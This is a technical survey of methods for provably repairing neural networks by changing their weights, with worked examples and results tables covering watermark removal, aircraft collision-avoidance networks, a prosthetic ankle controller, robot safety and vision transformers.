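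Repairing the output layer of the same example requires a larger change, 1.025 for a lead of 0.1. Only the second hidden neuron is on at (3, 4), so the repair has to change its two outgoing weights, which go from −1 and 1 to 0.025 and −0.025. If the other two weights stay the same, the first output becomes h₁ + 0.025h₂ and the second is the negative of that. Neither hidden value can be negative, so the second output never exceeds the first. This minimal repair of one input therefore prevents the network from ranking label 2 above label 1 on any input.

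### Removing watermarks and correcting an aircraft network

Goldberger and colleagues applied the method to watermarks. A watermark is an input that a vendor has trained a network to label in an unexpected way, so that the vendor can later recognise a copy of the network. If a small weight change stops the network from giving that label, the watermark is weak evidence of ownership.

One experiment used a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 150 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, trained on 100 watermarks. Only the 1,500 weights of its output layer could change. For each watermark, there was a change to these weights that removed it. Minimising the largest change to any single weight also made it possible to remove all 100 together.

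| Watermarks targeted | Measure minimised | Average size of change | Average accuracy afterwards | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 97% | – |
| 1 | largest change | 0.34 | 87% | 86–88% |
| 5 | largest change | 0.79 | 59% | 47–80% |
| 25 | largest change | 1.86 | 9% | 0.3–41% |
| 100 | largest change | 2.18 | 5% | – |
| 1 | sum of changes | 27.95 | 94% | 56–97% |
| 5 | sum of changes | 118.09 | 86% | 51–97% |

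Minimising the largest change adjusted almost all the weights slightly and lowered accuracy by about ten points every time. Minimising the sum of the changes adjusted a single weight by a large amount in the case the paper plots. This usually lowered accuracy only a little, but in the worst case accuracy fell to 56%, presumably because the weight came from a neuron that many ordinary digits activate.

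The hardest watermark to remove needed a 26% larger change than the easiest under the first measure, and a 67% larger one under the second. Whenever a single watermark was removed, the new label was the one that had scored second highest before. A vendor can therefore look for watermarks with a wide gap between the top two scores.

In one of Goldberger and colleagues' runs that minimised the sum, a change aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100 without much loss of accuracy. This is a reason to doubt their conclusion that 100 watermarks are enough for this network, which they base on the fact that removing them all ruins it. Their measurements also cover only the output layer. A smaller change elsewhere might remove the same watermark, so the measurements give an upper limit on how much an attacker has to change.

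The sum was harder to minimise in these experiments, and the group stopped at five watermarks. Once each watermark has a fixed target label, minimising the sum is also a linear program, because the pair of inequalities used earlier for |w − 1| can replace the absolute values. The group used a verifier instead, arguing that absolute values rule out a linear program, so the limit of five comes from their encoding. They report no solving times for the watermark experiments.

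Their second use was error correction, on one of the 45 networks of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system. Under certain conditions the network should have advised a weak turn or none, but it did not always do so. They repaired one known violation of this rule, used a verifier to find another, and repaired both together. The first two repairs each changed one output weight and a third changed two, all by tiny amounts. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third repair. The network then handled the known violations correctly, but nobody had shown that it followed the rule everywhere. This may be because the repairs changed so few weights while the violations lay far apart.

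### Several layers

*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends this approach to several layers. Its tool, 3M-DNN, avoids multiplying unknown weights together by choosing in advance the values that should pass between layers.

Their example network has one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. At x = 1 the last hidden layer's values are 10 and 1. The first output is their sum, 11, and the second is the negative of that sum, −11. The repair must make the second output exceed the first by at least 0.1. Changing the hidden layers cannot do this, even if all three may change, because ReLU values are never negative and so the first output is never below the second. The smallest single-layer repair therefore changes the output layer, moving one weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21.

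To change two layers, 3M-DNN splits the network at a chosen hidden layer, called the separation layer, which is the second in this example. At x = 1, the values in that layer are 0.01 and 100. The search proposes new values, such as 0 and 100, which divides the repair into two problems. The first part of the network must produce exactly 0 and 100 at x = 1, and the second part must give the right label when it receives 0 and 100. Each problem is a single-layer repair that the method of Goldberger and colleagues can solve. The first repair requires a weight change of 0.01 and the second a change of 2.1, for a total of 2.11.

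Each part's repair is minimal for the proposed values, but other values or another separation layer may give a smaller total. In this example, changing two weights by a total of 2.02 is a smaller repair. Setting the weight of 0.01 into the second neuron of the last hidden layer to 0 makes that layer's values 10 and 0. Changing one output weight from 1 to −1.01 then gives outputs of −10.1 and −10. A search that cuts the network at the second hidden layer cannot find this repair, because both changed layers lie in the second part.

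There are infinitely many possible values, so 3M-DNN searches a grid of shifts and applies the same shift to every listed input. It keeps the best repair found until time runs out. Every repair it returns is sound for the listed inputs, but the method is neither complete nor guaranteed to find a minimal repair. Unlike a MILP solver stopped early, it gives no lower bound, so a user can't tell how far a result is from the best one.

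Refaeli and Katz tested three ways of searching the grid on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. Random search did badly. When it was used to correct one misclassified digit, the largest weight change averaged 0.152 and accuracy fell to 69%. Greedy search starts from no shift and repeatedly takes the neighbouring step that needs the smallest weight change. It reduced the average largest change to 0.0133 and kept accuracy at 94%. Monte Carlo tree search, which also tries less promising steps in case they lead to better ones later, performed about the same as greedy search. No single-layer query failed in any of the experiments.

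The comparison with a single free layer used 2,000 problems with one listed input and 2,000 with two:

| Listed inputs | Free layers | Average largest change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
| 1 | output and fourth hidden | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
| 2 | output | 0.0464 | 91.63% |
| 2 | output and fourth hidden | 0.0459 | 91.78% |

Freeing a second layer reduced the change by about 1% and barely affected accuracy. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

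Which layer can change may matter more than how many can. The greedy average of 0.0133 comes from 100 problems in which each half of the network could change any one of its layers. In the 2,000 single-input problems above, each half could change only its last layer, and the average was more than twice as large. The two experiments used different inputs, but their problems seem equally hard, since the averages were 0.0463 and 0.0459 when both used two listed inputs and the same restriction.

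The paper also reports one repair that changed three layers. After an hour, the largest weight change was 0.251, more than in any of the 2,000 repairs that each changed one layer to fix one input. Allowing more layers to change cannot increase the true minimum, so the search probably had not found it.

### A handful of weights

A repairer can also free a few individual weights. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, freed one or two at a time in a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and 22 parameters. The network had to give the right label throughout two small input regions. They used an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The solver can handle products of unknowns, so the free weights can be in different layers, but its worst-case solving time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

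Changing a single parameter could repair both regions for five of the 22 parameters, and changing two could do so for 119 of the 231 pairs. Only 95 pairs include at least one of those five, so at least 24 pairs succeeded although neither parameter was enough by itself. Testing the single parameters took two minutes in total, and testing the pairs took two and a half hours.

Changing fewer weights can reduce accuracy more. The best single-weight repair reduced it from 99.5% to 84%, while the best two-weight repair reduced it to 97%. With only one free weight, the solver may have to change that weight by a large amount.

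Allowing only a few weights in a single layer to change keeps the program linear and reduces the number of unknowns, but a poor choice of weights can rule out a repair. In 35 trials, Majd and colleagues freed ten randomly chosen neurons in a 64-neuron layer. Some of these choices made repair impossible, although it was possible when the whole layer could change. A later section describes methods that try to choose better than chance by ranking neurons according to their link to the fault.

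### What infeasibility proves

When an exact solver reports that a repair problem is infeasible, it has proved that no values of the free weights meet the specification while the other weights stay fixed. Changing a different set of weights may still work, as it did when Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet. In the example from Refaeli and Katz, changing one output weight is enough to repair the network, although changing three hidden layers together is not.

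A proof that a repair is infeasible does apply to some other problems. If the repair is infeasible with all of a layer's weights free, it is also infeasible with only some of them free. If it is infeasible for a list of inputs, it is also infeasible for any longer list or region that contains them, with the same weights free. An infeasible repair may become feasible when more weights are freed or some inputs are removed.

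Cohen and Stricman propose a search that drops every weight that fails alone and combines only the rest. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can miss valid combinations. In their experiment it would have tested 10 pairs and missed at least 24 that work.

Besides the choice of weights, the limit on weight changes, the margin or the bounds L and U may make the problem infeasible. The specification may also contradict itself, for example by listing the same input twice with different labels, in which case no choice of weights will help. A timeout does not show whether the problem is feasible.

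### Enlarging the free set

These results suggest an order in which to free weights:

1. Run the listed inputs through the network and compare the values that reach each layer. If two inputs with incompatible requirements arrive at a layer with identical values, no change to that layer or any later one can separate them, so start with an earlier layer.
2. Otherwise free the output layer. Without either-or conditions this is a linear program with no big-M constraints, so it needs no limit on the weight changes. If it finds a repair, test the repaired network on ordinary inputs before accepting it. Some hybrid methods improve the odds at this step by training the network first.
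3. If the output layer is infeasible or the repair does too much damage, free the last hidden layer and the biases after it. If this fails too, widen the limit on weight changes, recompute L and U and solve again before moving to an earlier layer.
4. If a whole layer takes too long, free some of its neurons. When a selection proves infeasible, keep it and add more neurons, because the proof rules out only that selection and smaller ones inside it.
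5. Free several layers only when no single layer gives an acceptable repair. A search such as 3M-DNN may then find one, but if it finds nothing, a repair may still exist.

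## A robot controller repaired by quadratic integer programming

Majd and colleagues applied exact repair to the controller of a powered lower-leg prosthesis in a paper for the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning. The controller is a neural network that computes the angle of the artificial ankle from the readings of sensors on the wearer's leg. The repair method, NNRepLayer, keeps the group's 2021 objective and adds requirements that can be met in more than one way. A companion workshop paper details the settings and results and verifies a repaired network on inputs near its repair samples.

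### The network and its data

The network has three hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and a single output, the ankle angle in degrees. Its inputs are the angle and angular velocity of the thigh and shin over a window of ten time steps, about forty numbers. The window captures the leg's recent motion and makes the network less sensitive to sensor noise.

The training data came from one healthy person walking without a prosthesis. Sensors on the thigh, shin and foot took readings 100 times a second, and the researchers calculated the ankle angle from the shin and foot readings. They trained the network to reproduce that angle from the thigh and shin readings alone. This method, called imitation learning, teaches a controller to copy recorded behaviour but doesn't limit what the network may output during an unfamiliar stride.

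### Three limits on the ankle angle

Write α(t) for the ankle angle the network chooses at time step t, and θ for the thigh angle. Majd and colleagues repaired the network for three requirements:

- a range: −14 ≤ α(t) ≤ 24 on the device, and a stricter α(t) ≤ 10 in simulation;
- a rate limit: |α(t) − α(t − 1)| ≤ Δ, with Δ set to 1.5 or 2;
- a forbidden combination: if −2 ≤ θ ≤ −0.5, then α(t) ≤ 1 or α(t) ≥ 3.

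The range keeps the prosthesis away from its mechanical end stops and prevents a sudden large angle from upsetting the wearer's balance. The rate limit smooths the motion. The workshop paper gives Δ in degrees per second, but the formula limits the change between control steps. At 100 steps a second, this would be a much looser limit. The forbidden combination represents a doctor's judgement that certain joint positions could harm a particular patient, for example by raising the risk of osteoarthritis.

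The range constraint is already linear. Splitting the absolute value in the rate limit into two inequalities makes that constraint linear too, since α(t − 1) is a known number at every sample. It is known because this version of the network receives its previous commands as inputs.

The forbidden combination is an either-or requirement, so it needs integer variables of its own. The "if" part costs nothing, because θ is an input and the repairer can check it before solving. For each sample with θ in the critical range, one binary variable β then selects the side. If L and U are lower and upper bounds on α, with L below 1 and U above 3, the constraints are:

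- α ≤ 1 + (U − 1)β
- α ≥ 3 − (3 − L)(1 − β)

With β = 0 the angle must be at most 1, and with β = 1 it must be at least 3.

### Setting up and solving the repair

The group used 150 recorded inputs for the repair, only some of which violated the requirement, and kept 2,000 others for testing. They tried freeing the output layer and the last hidden layer. The last hidden layer has 1,056 weights and biases, and freeing it requires up to 4,800 binary variables, one for each of its 32 neurons at each of the 150 samples. The forbidden combination adds at most 150 more. Freeing the output layer alone could not meet the requirement that rules out this combination.

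As in 2021, the objective is squared error plus the largest weight change, with the recorded ankle angles as targets. Where a recorded angle breaks the limit, the limit takes precedence, so nobody has to choose a corrected angle. Fine-tuning and retraining need corrected angles, so for those baselines the researchers labelled the violating samples by hand.

The Gurobi solver took an average of 112 seconds for the rate limit, 233 for the range and 480 for the forbidden combination, over 50 runs of each. The times varied a lot, and for the rate limit the standard deviation was larger than the average. On a bigger network, with 256 neurons per hidden layer and 1,000 repair samples, the group stopped Gurobi after ten hours and kept the best repair found so far, which corrected all the violations of the rate limit but had not been proved optimal.

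### Results on other inputs

The baselines were fine-tuning, retraining from scratch and REASSURE, the patch-network method of Fu and Li. Fine-tuning and retraining continued until every violating repair sample met the requirement, so it is more informative to compare the methods on the held-out inputs. In the table, "change in output" is the average difference between the repaired and the original network's ankle angles.

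| Requirement | Method | Violations fixed | Correct inputs broken | Change in output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | exact repair | 99% | 0.09% | 1.4° | 233 |
| | REASSURE | 97% | 0% | 2.3° | 14 |
| | fine-tuning | 97% | 0.95% | 1.2° | 25 |
| | retraining | 98% | 0.65% | 1.4° | 127 |
| Rate limit | exact repair | 98% | 0.19% | 0.5° | 112 |
| | REASSURE | 19% | 85% | 0.6° | 30 |
| | fine-tuning | 88% | 2.47% | 0.6° | 8 |
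| | retraining | 98% | 0.28% | 0.5° | 101 |
| Forbidden combination | exact repair | 93% | 0.11% | 0.35° | 480 |
| | REASSURE | infeasible | – | – | – |
| | fine-tuning | 72% | 0.27% | 0.7° | 18 |
| | retraining | 76% | 0.12% | 0.31° | 180 |

Retraining did about as well as exact repair on the range and the rate limit and took less time, although it needed the original training data and the hand-made labels. Exact repair was clearly better only on the forbidden combination. This may be because gradient descent lowers an average error, and an angle of 2 is a good compromise between targets of 1 and 3 even though it lies in the middle of the forbidden band.

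The REASSURE result for the rate limit is surprising because Fu and Li designed the method to act almost only on the faulty region. The result comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so it would be worth repeating independently.

The change in output roughly indicates how much tracking error the repair adds, because it is measured against the original network's output, not the person's actual gait. Some of the change is also unavoidable, since under the simulated range limit any repair has to bring every angle above 10° down to 10° or less.

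### Walking on the device

The group then tested the range and rate repairs on a real prosthetic ankle, but tested the repair for the forbidden combination only in simulation. The same healthy person, who had no amputation, walked for ten minutes with the device attached to a carbon-fibre structure around the lower leg. The device's weight and off-centre position encourage slower, lopsided steps that differ from the training data, which makes the test harder than a replay of normal walking. The workshop paper plots the ankle signals, shaded by each input's distance from the nearest repair sample, but doesn't report the number of violations.

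### Between the samples

The integer program guarantees that the repaired controller meets the requirement at the 150 repair samples. For other inputs, the evidence so far is statistical. In the test of the forbidden combination, the repaired controller was still wrong on 7% of the test inputs that had violated the requirement before the repair.

For the range requirement, Majd and colleagues also alternated repair with verification. After each repair, a verifier based on integer programming searched the neighbourhood of each sample for an input that broke the limit. A neighbourhood of radius ε contains every input whose numbers each differ from the sample's by at most ε. They included any violating inputs in the next repair. After one round, the network was provably safe within radius 0.5 of every sample they checked. Within radius 1, it was provably safe for 88% of these samples after the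 second round and for all of them after the third.

These proofs cover every input in the boxes, including inputs nobody recorded, but not the space outside. An input leaves a sample's box as soon as one of its forty or so readings differs from the sample's by more than 1, so an unusual stride could easily fall outside every box. The workshop paper also proves that if the loop runs over the whole target region and stops, the network is safe throughout that region, but the experiment established safety only near the samples.

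### When safety depends on future states

All three requirements restrict the network's output, so a few lines of code after the network could guarantee any one of them at every input by moving a forbidden angle to the nearest permitted one. Repair has the advantage of fitting the network to the recorded gait while enforcing the limit.

There is no such simple rule for the pressure under the wearer's heel, because it depends on how the leg and the device respond to the command. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) handles this case with a second network, which uses recent sensor readings and the planned ankle angles to predict limb movements and heel pressures for the next 30 steps. The pressure at each of four heel sensors must stay below 50 newtons per square centimetre throughout. The repair changes the controller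 and leaves the predictive model fixed.

If both networks use ReLU, the integer program could in principle include the frozen model as extra layers after the controller. The model's 512 hidden neurons would add as many as 512 binary variables per sample to those for the controller. The 2024 method, SARP, avoids this by using gradient descent instead of integer programming, so it can change all the controller's layers at once and work with any differentiable model.

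SARP turns the constraints into penalties with the augmented Lagrangian method. Suppose the original output is 1.1, and the repaired output y should stay close to it without exceeding 0.5. Minimising (y − 1.1)² plus a squared penalty of (μ/2)(y − 0.5)² gives y = 0.67 when μ is 5 and y = 0.52 when μ is 50. The squared penalty alone never quite brings y down to the limit. Adding a linear penalty of 1.2 for each unit above 0.5 moves the minimum to exactly 0.5. The right size of the linear penalty isn't known in advance, so SARP adjusts both penalties after each round of gradient descent and stops when every training sample passes a safety check.

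A controller that passes therefore satisfies the constraints at the training samples, as the integer program's solution does, but only according to the predictive model. If the model underestimates the pressure, the real pressure can exceed the limit at a sample that passed. Unlike the integer program, SARP is also not complete and does not prove that its repair is the best one. Majd and colleagues suggest checking a wider region with a verification tool and adding any violations to the training samples.

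The first test of SARP used a simulated robot driving through a hospital, with a model that predicted collisions one step ahead. Over 200 test runs, SARP raised the share that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of time the robot stayed at least 0.3 metres from obstacles from 74.4% to 97.8%. With two safe reinforcement-learning methods, the robot kept that distance at least 99.4% of the time, but they needed between 18 and 34 hours of simulated driving to approach SARP's success in reaching goals, compared with three and a half hours for SARP. SARP's results depended on the accuracy of the collision model. When the model was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached fewer than 90% of its goals.

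On the prosthesis, the repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe test samples, and heel pressure stayed within the limit when a healthy person walked on the device. The repair worked even when the controller had no pressure readings as inputs, which is useful because measuring foot pressure in daily use is expensive. However, the controller's error on previously safe inputs rose by 30% without those readings, compared with 2% with them. The study again had one participant.

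### Guarantees over whole trajectories

Predicting a collision only one step ahead can be too late to prevent it, because a car approaching an obstacle may still be in a safe position but already be moving too fast to stop. *ReachECO*, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore works backwards from a possible collision until it finds a step at which a different action would still help.

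The method first computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. If this set includes an unsafe state, the method works backward from it one step at a time, looking for alternative actions. The fixes for different failures may conflict, because the controller applies one action throughout each small cell of the state space. The integer solver CP-SAT therefore chooses the actions for all the cells together, keeping them close to the original actions where possible.

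In one test, a simulated car avoided two obstacles in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the analysis could not rule out a collision at the third time step. The possible collision may have been a rare failure that sampling missed, or a result of overestimating the reachable states. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed the analysis. In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired five controllers and proved that, from the chosen starting states, none would ever let the car hit the one in front.

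This is a much stronger result than safety at a list of samples, but it needs equations that describe how the system moves, which are hard to write for a person walking on a prosthesis. ReachECO also requires controllers with a finite set of cells, and its tests so far involve systems with few state variables.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that was proven safe before a new obstacle appeared. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. B must also satisfy B(next state) ≤ λB(current state), for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore starts at or below 0 and never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

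Here B is itself a neural network, and the first step is to try to repair its last layer near the new obstacle without changing the controller. Like the output-layer repairs described earlier, this is a linear program. It imposes the conditions at the points of a grid, with a margin large enough to cover any change in B between neighbouring points. The conditions therefore hold everywhere in the repair region, which the 150 samples in the prosthesis repair could not ensure. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, two variables need 100 points and forty would need 10⁴⁰.

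If the linear program cannot satisfy all the conditions, Lv and colleagues adjust the controller by gradient descent, using the amount of violation as the loss and solving the linear program again after each update. If that fails too, they retrain the controller and certificate inside the repair region. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together where the system moves between regions.

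The tests covered four small control problems, with five obstacles added to each. The method restored the proof every time, while retraining from scratch usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit. The first obstacle was the hardest, and on two of the problems it required local retraining, which brought the total time to 322 seconds on one and 932 on the other. After that, the linear program was usually enough, and a repair took between 11 and 85 seconds on average, depending on the problem. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controllers.

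## Avoiding integer variables with linear programming

A hidden-layer repair needs binary variables only because the new weights may switch neurons on or off at the listed inputs. If the repairer decides in advance which neurons are on at each input, every ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero, and the network's outputs become linear in the free weights. The repair is then a linear program (LP), which can be solved in polynomial time. But the LP allows only one on/off pattern for each input, so it can miss the smallest repair or have no solution when a repair exists.

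### Keeping the pattern in the ordinary network

In the earlier worked example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1.1) must output at most 0.5 at x = 2 and at least 0.9 at x = 1, and the repair may change the second unit's weight w and bias b. Keeping that unit off at x = 1 requires w + b ≤ 0, and the condition at x = 2 requires 2w + b ≥ 1.5. The smallest change that meets both conditions sets w = 1.5 and b = −1.5, a total change of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the exact optimum.

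The change is larger, but the program has no binary variables or big-M constraints, so the repairer doesn't need the bounds L and U or a limit on how far the weights may move.

### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur keep the activation pattern constant by changing the architecture. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original. The first copy runs as usual and determines which neurons are on. The second copy computes the output, but each of its neurons passes its sum if the matching neuron in the first copy is on and blocks it otherwise, regardless of the sum's sign. When both copies have the original weights, the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the second copy and leaves the first copy unchanged.

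In the example, the second unit now contributes wx + b whenever x is above 1.1 and nothing otherwise. The only condition left is 2w + b ≥ 1.5, and the smallest total change that meets it is 0.3, from raising w to 1.3. The second unit stays off at x = 1 in the decoupled network, but in the ordinary network the same weights would switch it on and lower the output there to 0.8, which breaks the specification.

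The drawback is a jump in the output at x = 1.1. The output is 1.1 just below this point but drops to 0.77 just above it, where the second unit contributes 1.3 × 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.33. Fu and Li criticise decoupling for introducing such jumps, which ordinary ReLU networks never have. In a controller, two almost identical sensor readings could produce noticeably different commands.

Decoupling can also make a repair possible. For the first section's network with its sign reversed, y = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x), no change to the two weights leaving x could meet the two-point specification. In the decoupled version, raising them to 1.6 and 2.13 meets it, though the output then jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1. Since the two architectures allow different repairs, a proof that a decoupled layer cannot meet a specification does not show that the ordinary layer cannot.

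To set up the program for a large network, the repairer computes how strongly each output at each listed input responds to each free weight. These sensitivities form a matrix J, called the Jacobian. The repaired output is N(x) + JΔ, where N(x) is the original output and Δ lists the weight changes. In the example, the output at x = 2 is 1.1 − 2Δw − Δb. This formula is exact for changes of any size in a decoupled network, whereas in an ordinary network it would hold only while the changes were too small to switch a neuron on or off. The program has one column per free weight and one row per inequality in the specification, plus a few more to express the objective.

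The idea extends to smooth activation functions such as tanh. The second copy then replaces each function with its tangent line at the sum the first copy computes. Point repair is still a linear program, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's guarantee still holds.

### From points to regions

Because the first copy never changes, the linear regions do not move. Within each region the repaired network computes a linear function plus a constant, so its output at any point is a weighted average of its outputs at the region's corners. If the permitted outputs form a convex set that contains the output at every corner, it also contains every other output in the region. Region repair therefore reduces to point repair at the corners.

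Sotoudeh and Thakur's example requires the first section's network to output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network bends at x = 1, which splits this range into two pieces, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. The point x = 1 belongs to both, and the program has to include it twice, once with each on/off pattern, because the output of a repaired decoupled network may jump there. The smallest repair lowers one weight from 1 to 0.8. The outputs are then −0.4 and −0.8 at the ends of the first piece, and −0.8 and −0.7 at the ends of the second.

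This reduction is exact, but it requires finding all the pieces first. In theory, their number grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions. One of the aircraft networks has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 90,000 pieces for a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion for a five-dimensional box. The enumeration tool that Sotoudeh and Thakur used handles only lines and planes, so their region repairs are limited to those.

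### Results with decoupled networks

On SqueezeNet, repairing the best layer reduced accuracy on ordinary images by between 1.1 and 5.3 percentage points, depending on how many difficult photographs the repair covered. Each repair took between 100 seconds and eight and a half minutes. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same 500 or so images on which they report the drop in accuracy, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Trying all ten layers in turn took more than four hours for the full set of 752 photographs.

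They also repaired a digit classifier along whole lines, each from a clean image to its foggy version. The table compares these repairs with two fine-tuning runs that differ only in learning rate. Fine-tuning used as many randomly sampled points on the lines as there were corners in the linear program.

| Lines | Corners | Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Seconds |
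|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | repair of layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 115 |
| | | repair of layer 3 (output) | 5.7 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
| | | fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 0.6 |
| | | fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 16,024 | repair of layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 656 |
| | | repair of layer 3 (output) | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 |
| | | fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| | | fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 |

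Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the low drawdown of their method to its minimal weight changes. The figures only partly support this. With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning run lost less accuracy than the output-layer repair and gained more, but a poor choice of learning rate made fine-tuning much worse.

The third experiment repaired an aircraft network on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. The repair took 21 seconds, even though the slices had more than 150,000 corners. Only the output layer could be repaired. All 5,466 test points that had been correct before the repair stayed correct. However, the repaired network is proven to follow the safety rule only on the slices, which have no volume within the region where the rule applies.

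### Repair without a second copy

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) return to the ordinary network in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, APRNN, adds a linear constraint for every neuron at every listed input to keep the neuron's sum on a chosen side of zero. It lets the solver change one layer's weights and the biases of that layer and all later ones. In the example, letting the output's bias change as well lowers the objective value of the fixed-pattern repair from 0.9 to 0.8.

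Instead of keeping the pattern that a listed input has before the repair, the user can impose the pattern of another input, called a reference point. If x = 2 is the reference point for both inputs in the example, the second unit must be on at both, and the linear program finds the repair of size 0.6. The user of APRNN has to guess a good pattern, whereas an integer program would search all of them.

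Tao and colleagues give an example in which finding a repair depends on the guess. The outputs at 2.5 and 3.5 must be at most 0.4 and 0.5, and the output at 3 must be at least 0.5. All three inputs lie in the same linear region, so the output at 3 is the average of the other two and can't exceed 0.45. The decoupled method therefore fails, as does APRNN if it keeps the original pattern. APRNN succeeds with 1.5 as the reference point for the first input. It is sound but not complete, so when it reports failure, different reference points may still work.

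For regions, APRNN avoids enumerating linear pieces by forcing each region to fit inside a single one. Linear pieces are convex, so if all the corners of a polytope have the same on/off pattern, every point inside has it too. APRNN first adjusts the weights layer by layer until each polytope's corners share a pattern, then repairs the outputs at the corners.

In another small example, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3, and the network bends at x = 2. Repairing only the two ends of this interval leaves an output of 0.532 at the bend. APRNN first moves the bend to x = 3 and then changes the output layer, and the output then rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4.

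Requiring a network to be linear across a large region is restrictive, so the user may have to divide the region into smaller pieces. APRNN also needs a list of the region's corners. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴. APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, so it can handle high-dimensional regions only if they have few corners.

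In one experiment with such regions, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each to seven angles between −30° and 30°. For each digit, they required the label 8 throughout the polytope whose corners were its seven rotated images. The repair took 59 seconds and did not reduce accuracy on clean digits. Each polytope contains blends of its seven images but generally not the digit at intermediate angles. Even so, when they tested the same five digits in one-degree steps, accuracy rose from 36% to 99%.

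On an aircraft network, they first repaired 24 five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds. This corrected all 169,625 violations in a test set outside the boxes, but made 0.6% of about 284 million previously safe test points unsafe. They then covered the whole input region of each of the network's five safety properties with 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterpart of triangles. After a 102-second repair, the network provably met all five properties everywhere they apply. This is a far stronger result than safety on ten slices. However, the properties do not determine which of the permitted advisories is best.

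The largest network APRNN repaired was VGG19, an image classifier with 143.7 million parameters. Tao and colleagues corrected 50 misclassified images at a time on VGG19 and on ResNet152, which has 60.2 million. Each repair took between half an hour and just over an hour and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.33 percentage points. Their own implementation of the decoupled method ran out of memory on both networks.

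### Thousands of images on a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them together in a series of encoder layers, and uses a final linear layer to compute a score for each class. The encoder layers contain operations that APRNN cannot encode. But if only the final layer may change, there is no on/off pattern to hold fixed, and repair is already a linear program. This program is difficult to solve because it is large. With 1,000 classes, each image requires 999 comparisons between the correct class and the others, and every weight of the layer is an unknown.

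Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, shrink the linear program by letting only the weights of classes in the repair list change. Scores for all other classes then stay the same, so one constraint per image covers them all, requiring the correct class's new score to exceed the highest original score. The remaining constraints compare the correct class with the other listed classes. For 700 images from 14 classes, this cuts the number of comparisons from 699,300 to 9,800. On ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, solving time fell from almost eight hours to 261 seconds. The full program ran out of memory beyond 700 images.

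The tool, PRoViT, is sound but can miss repairs that the full program would find. One reason is that the single constraint uses the highest original score among all classes. If that score belongs to another listed class, the repair could lower it, but the constraint still requires the correct class's score to exceed the old value.

These are the results of the reduced program on the larger ViT-L/32:

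| Images repaired | Classes | Accuracy lost on ordinary images (points) | Accuracy gained on similar images (points) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 0.01 | 35.3 | 1,598 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,095 |

The lists are less varied than their length suggests, because their 10,000 images come from only 100 photographs. Nawas and colleagues took five photographs per class and made 500 images from each set of five by adding fog, frost, snow or extra brightness at five strengths and rotating the results. The gain on similar images is more informative because it was measured on 45 other photographs per class with the same kinds of corruption.

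The same method lowered accuracy more in convolutional networks. Repairing them on 2,000 images reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 11.3 percentage points for ResNet152 and about 1 point for VGG19. Nawas and colleagues conclude that repairing the last layer suits vision transformers particularly well, but leave explaining why to future work.

### Patching one linear region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, leaves every original weight in place and adds a patch to the output. For each faulty input, it finds the linear region that contains the input and looks for a linear correction p(x) = cx + d that makes the output acceptable throughout that region. A small support network g confines the correction. Its value is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside, at a steepness γ that the user sets. If K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every input, the patch is

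ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

When g is 1, this equals p. When g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output returns.

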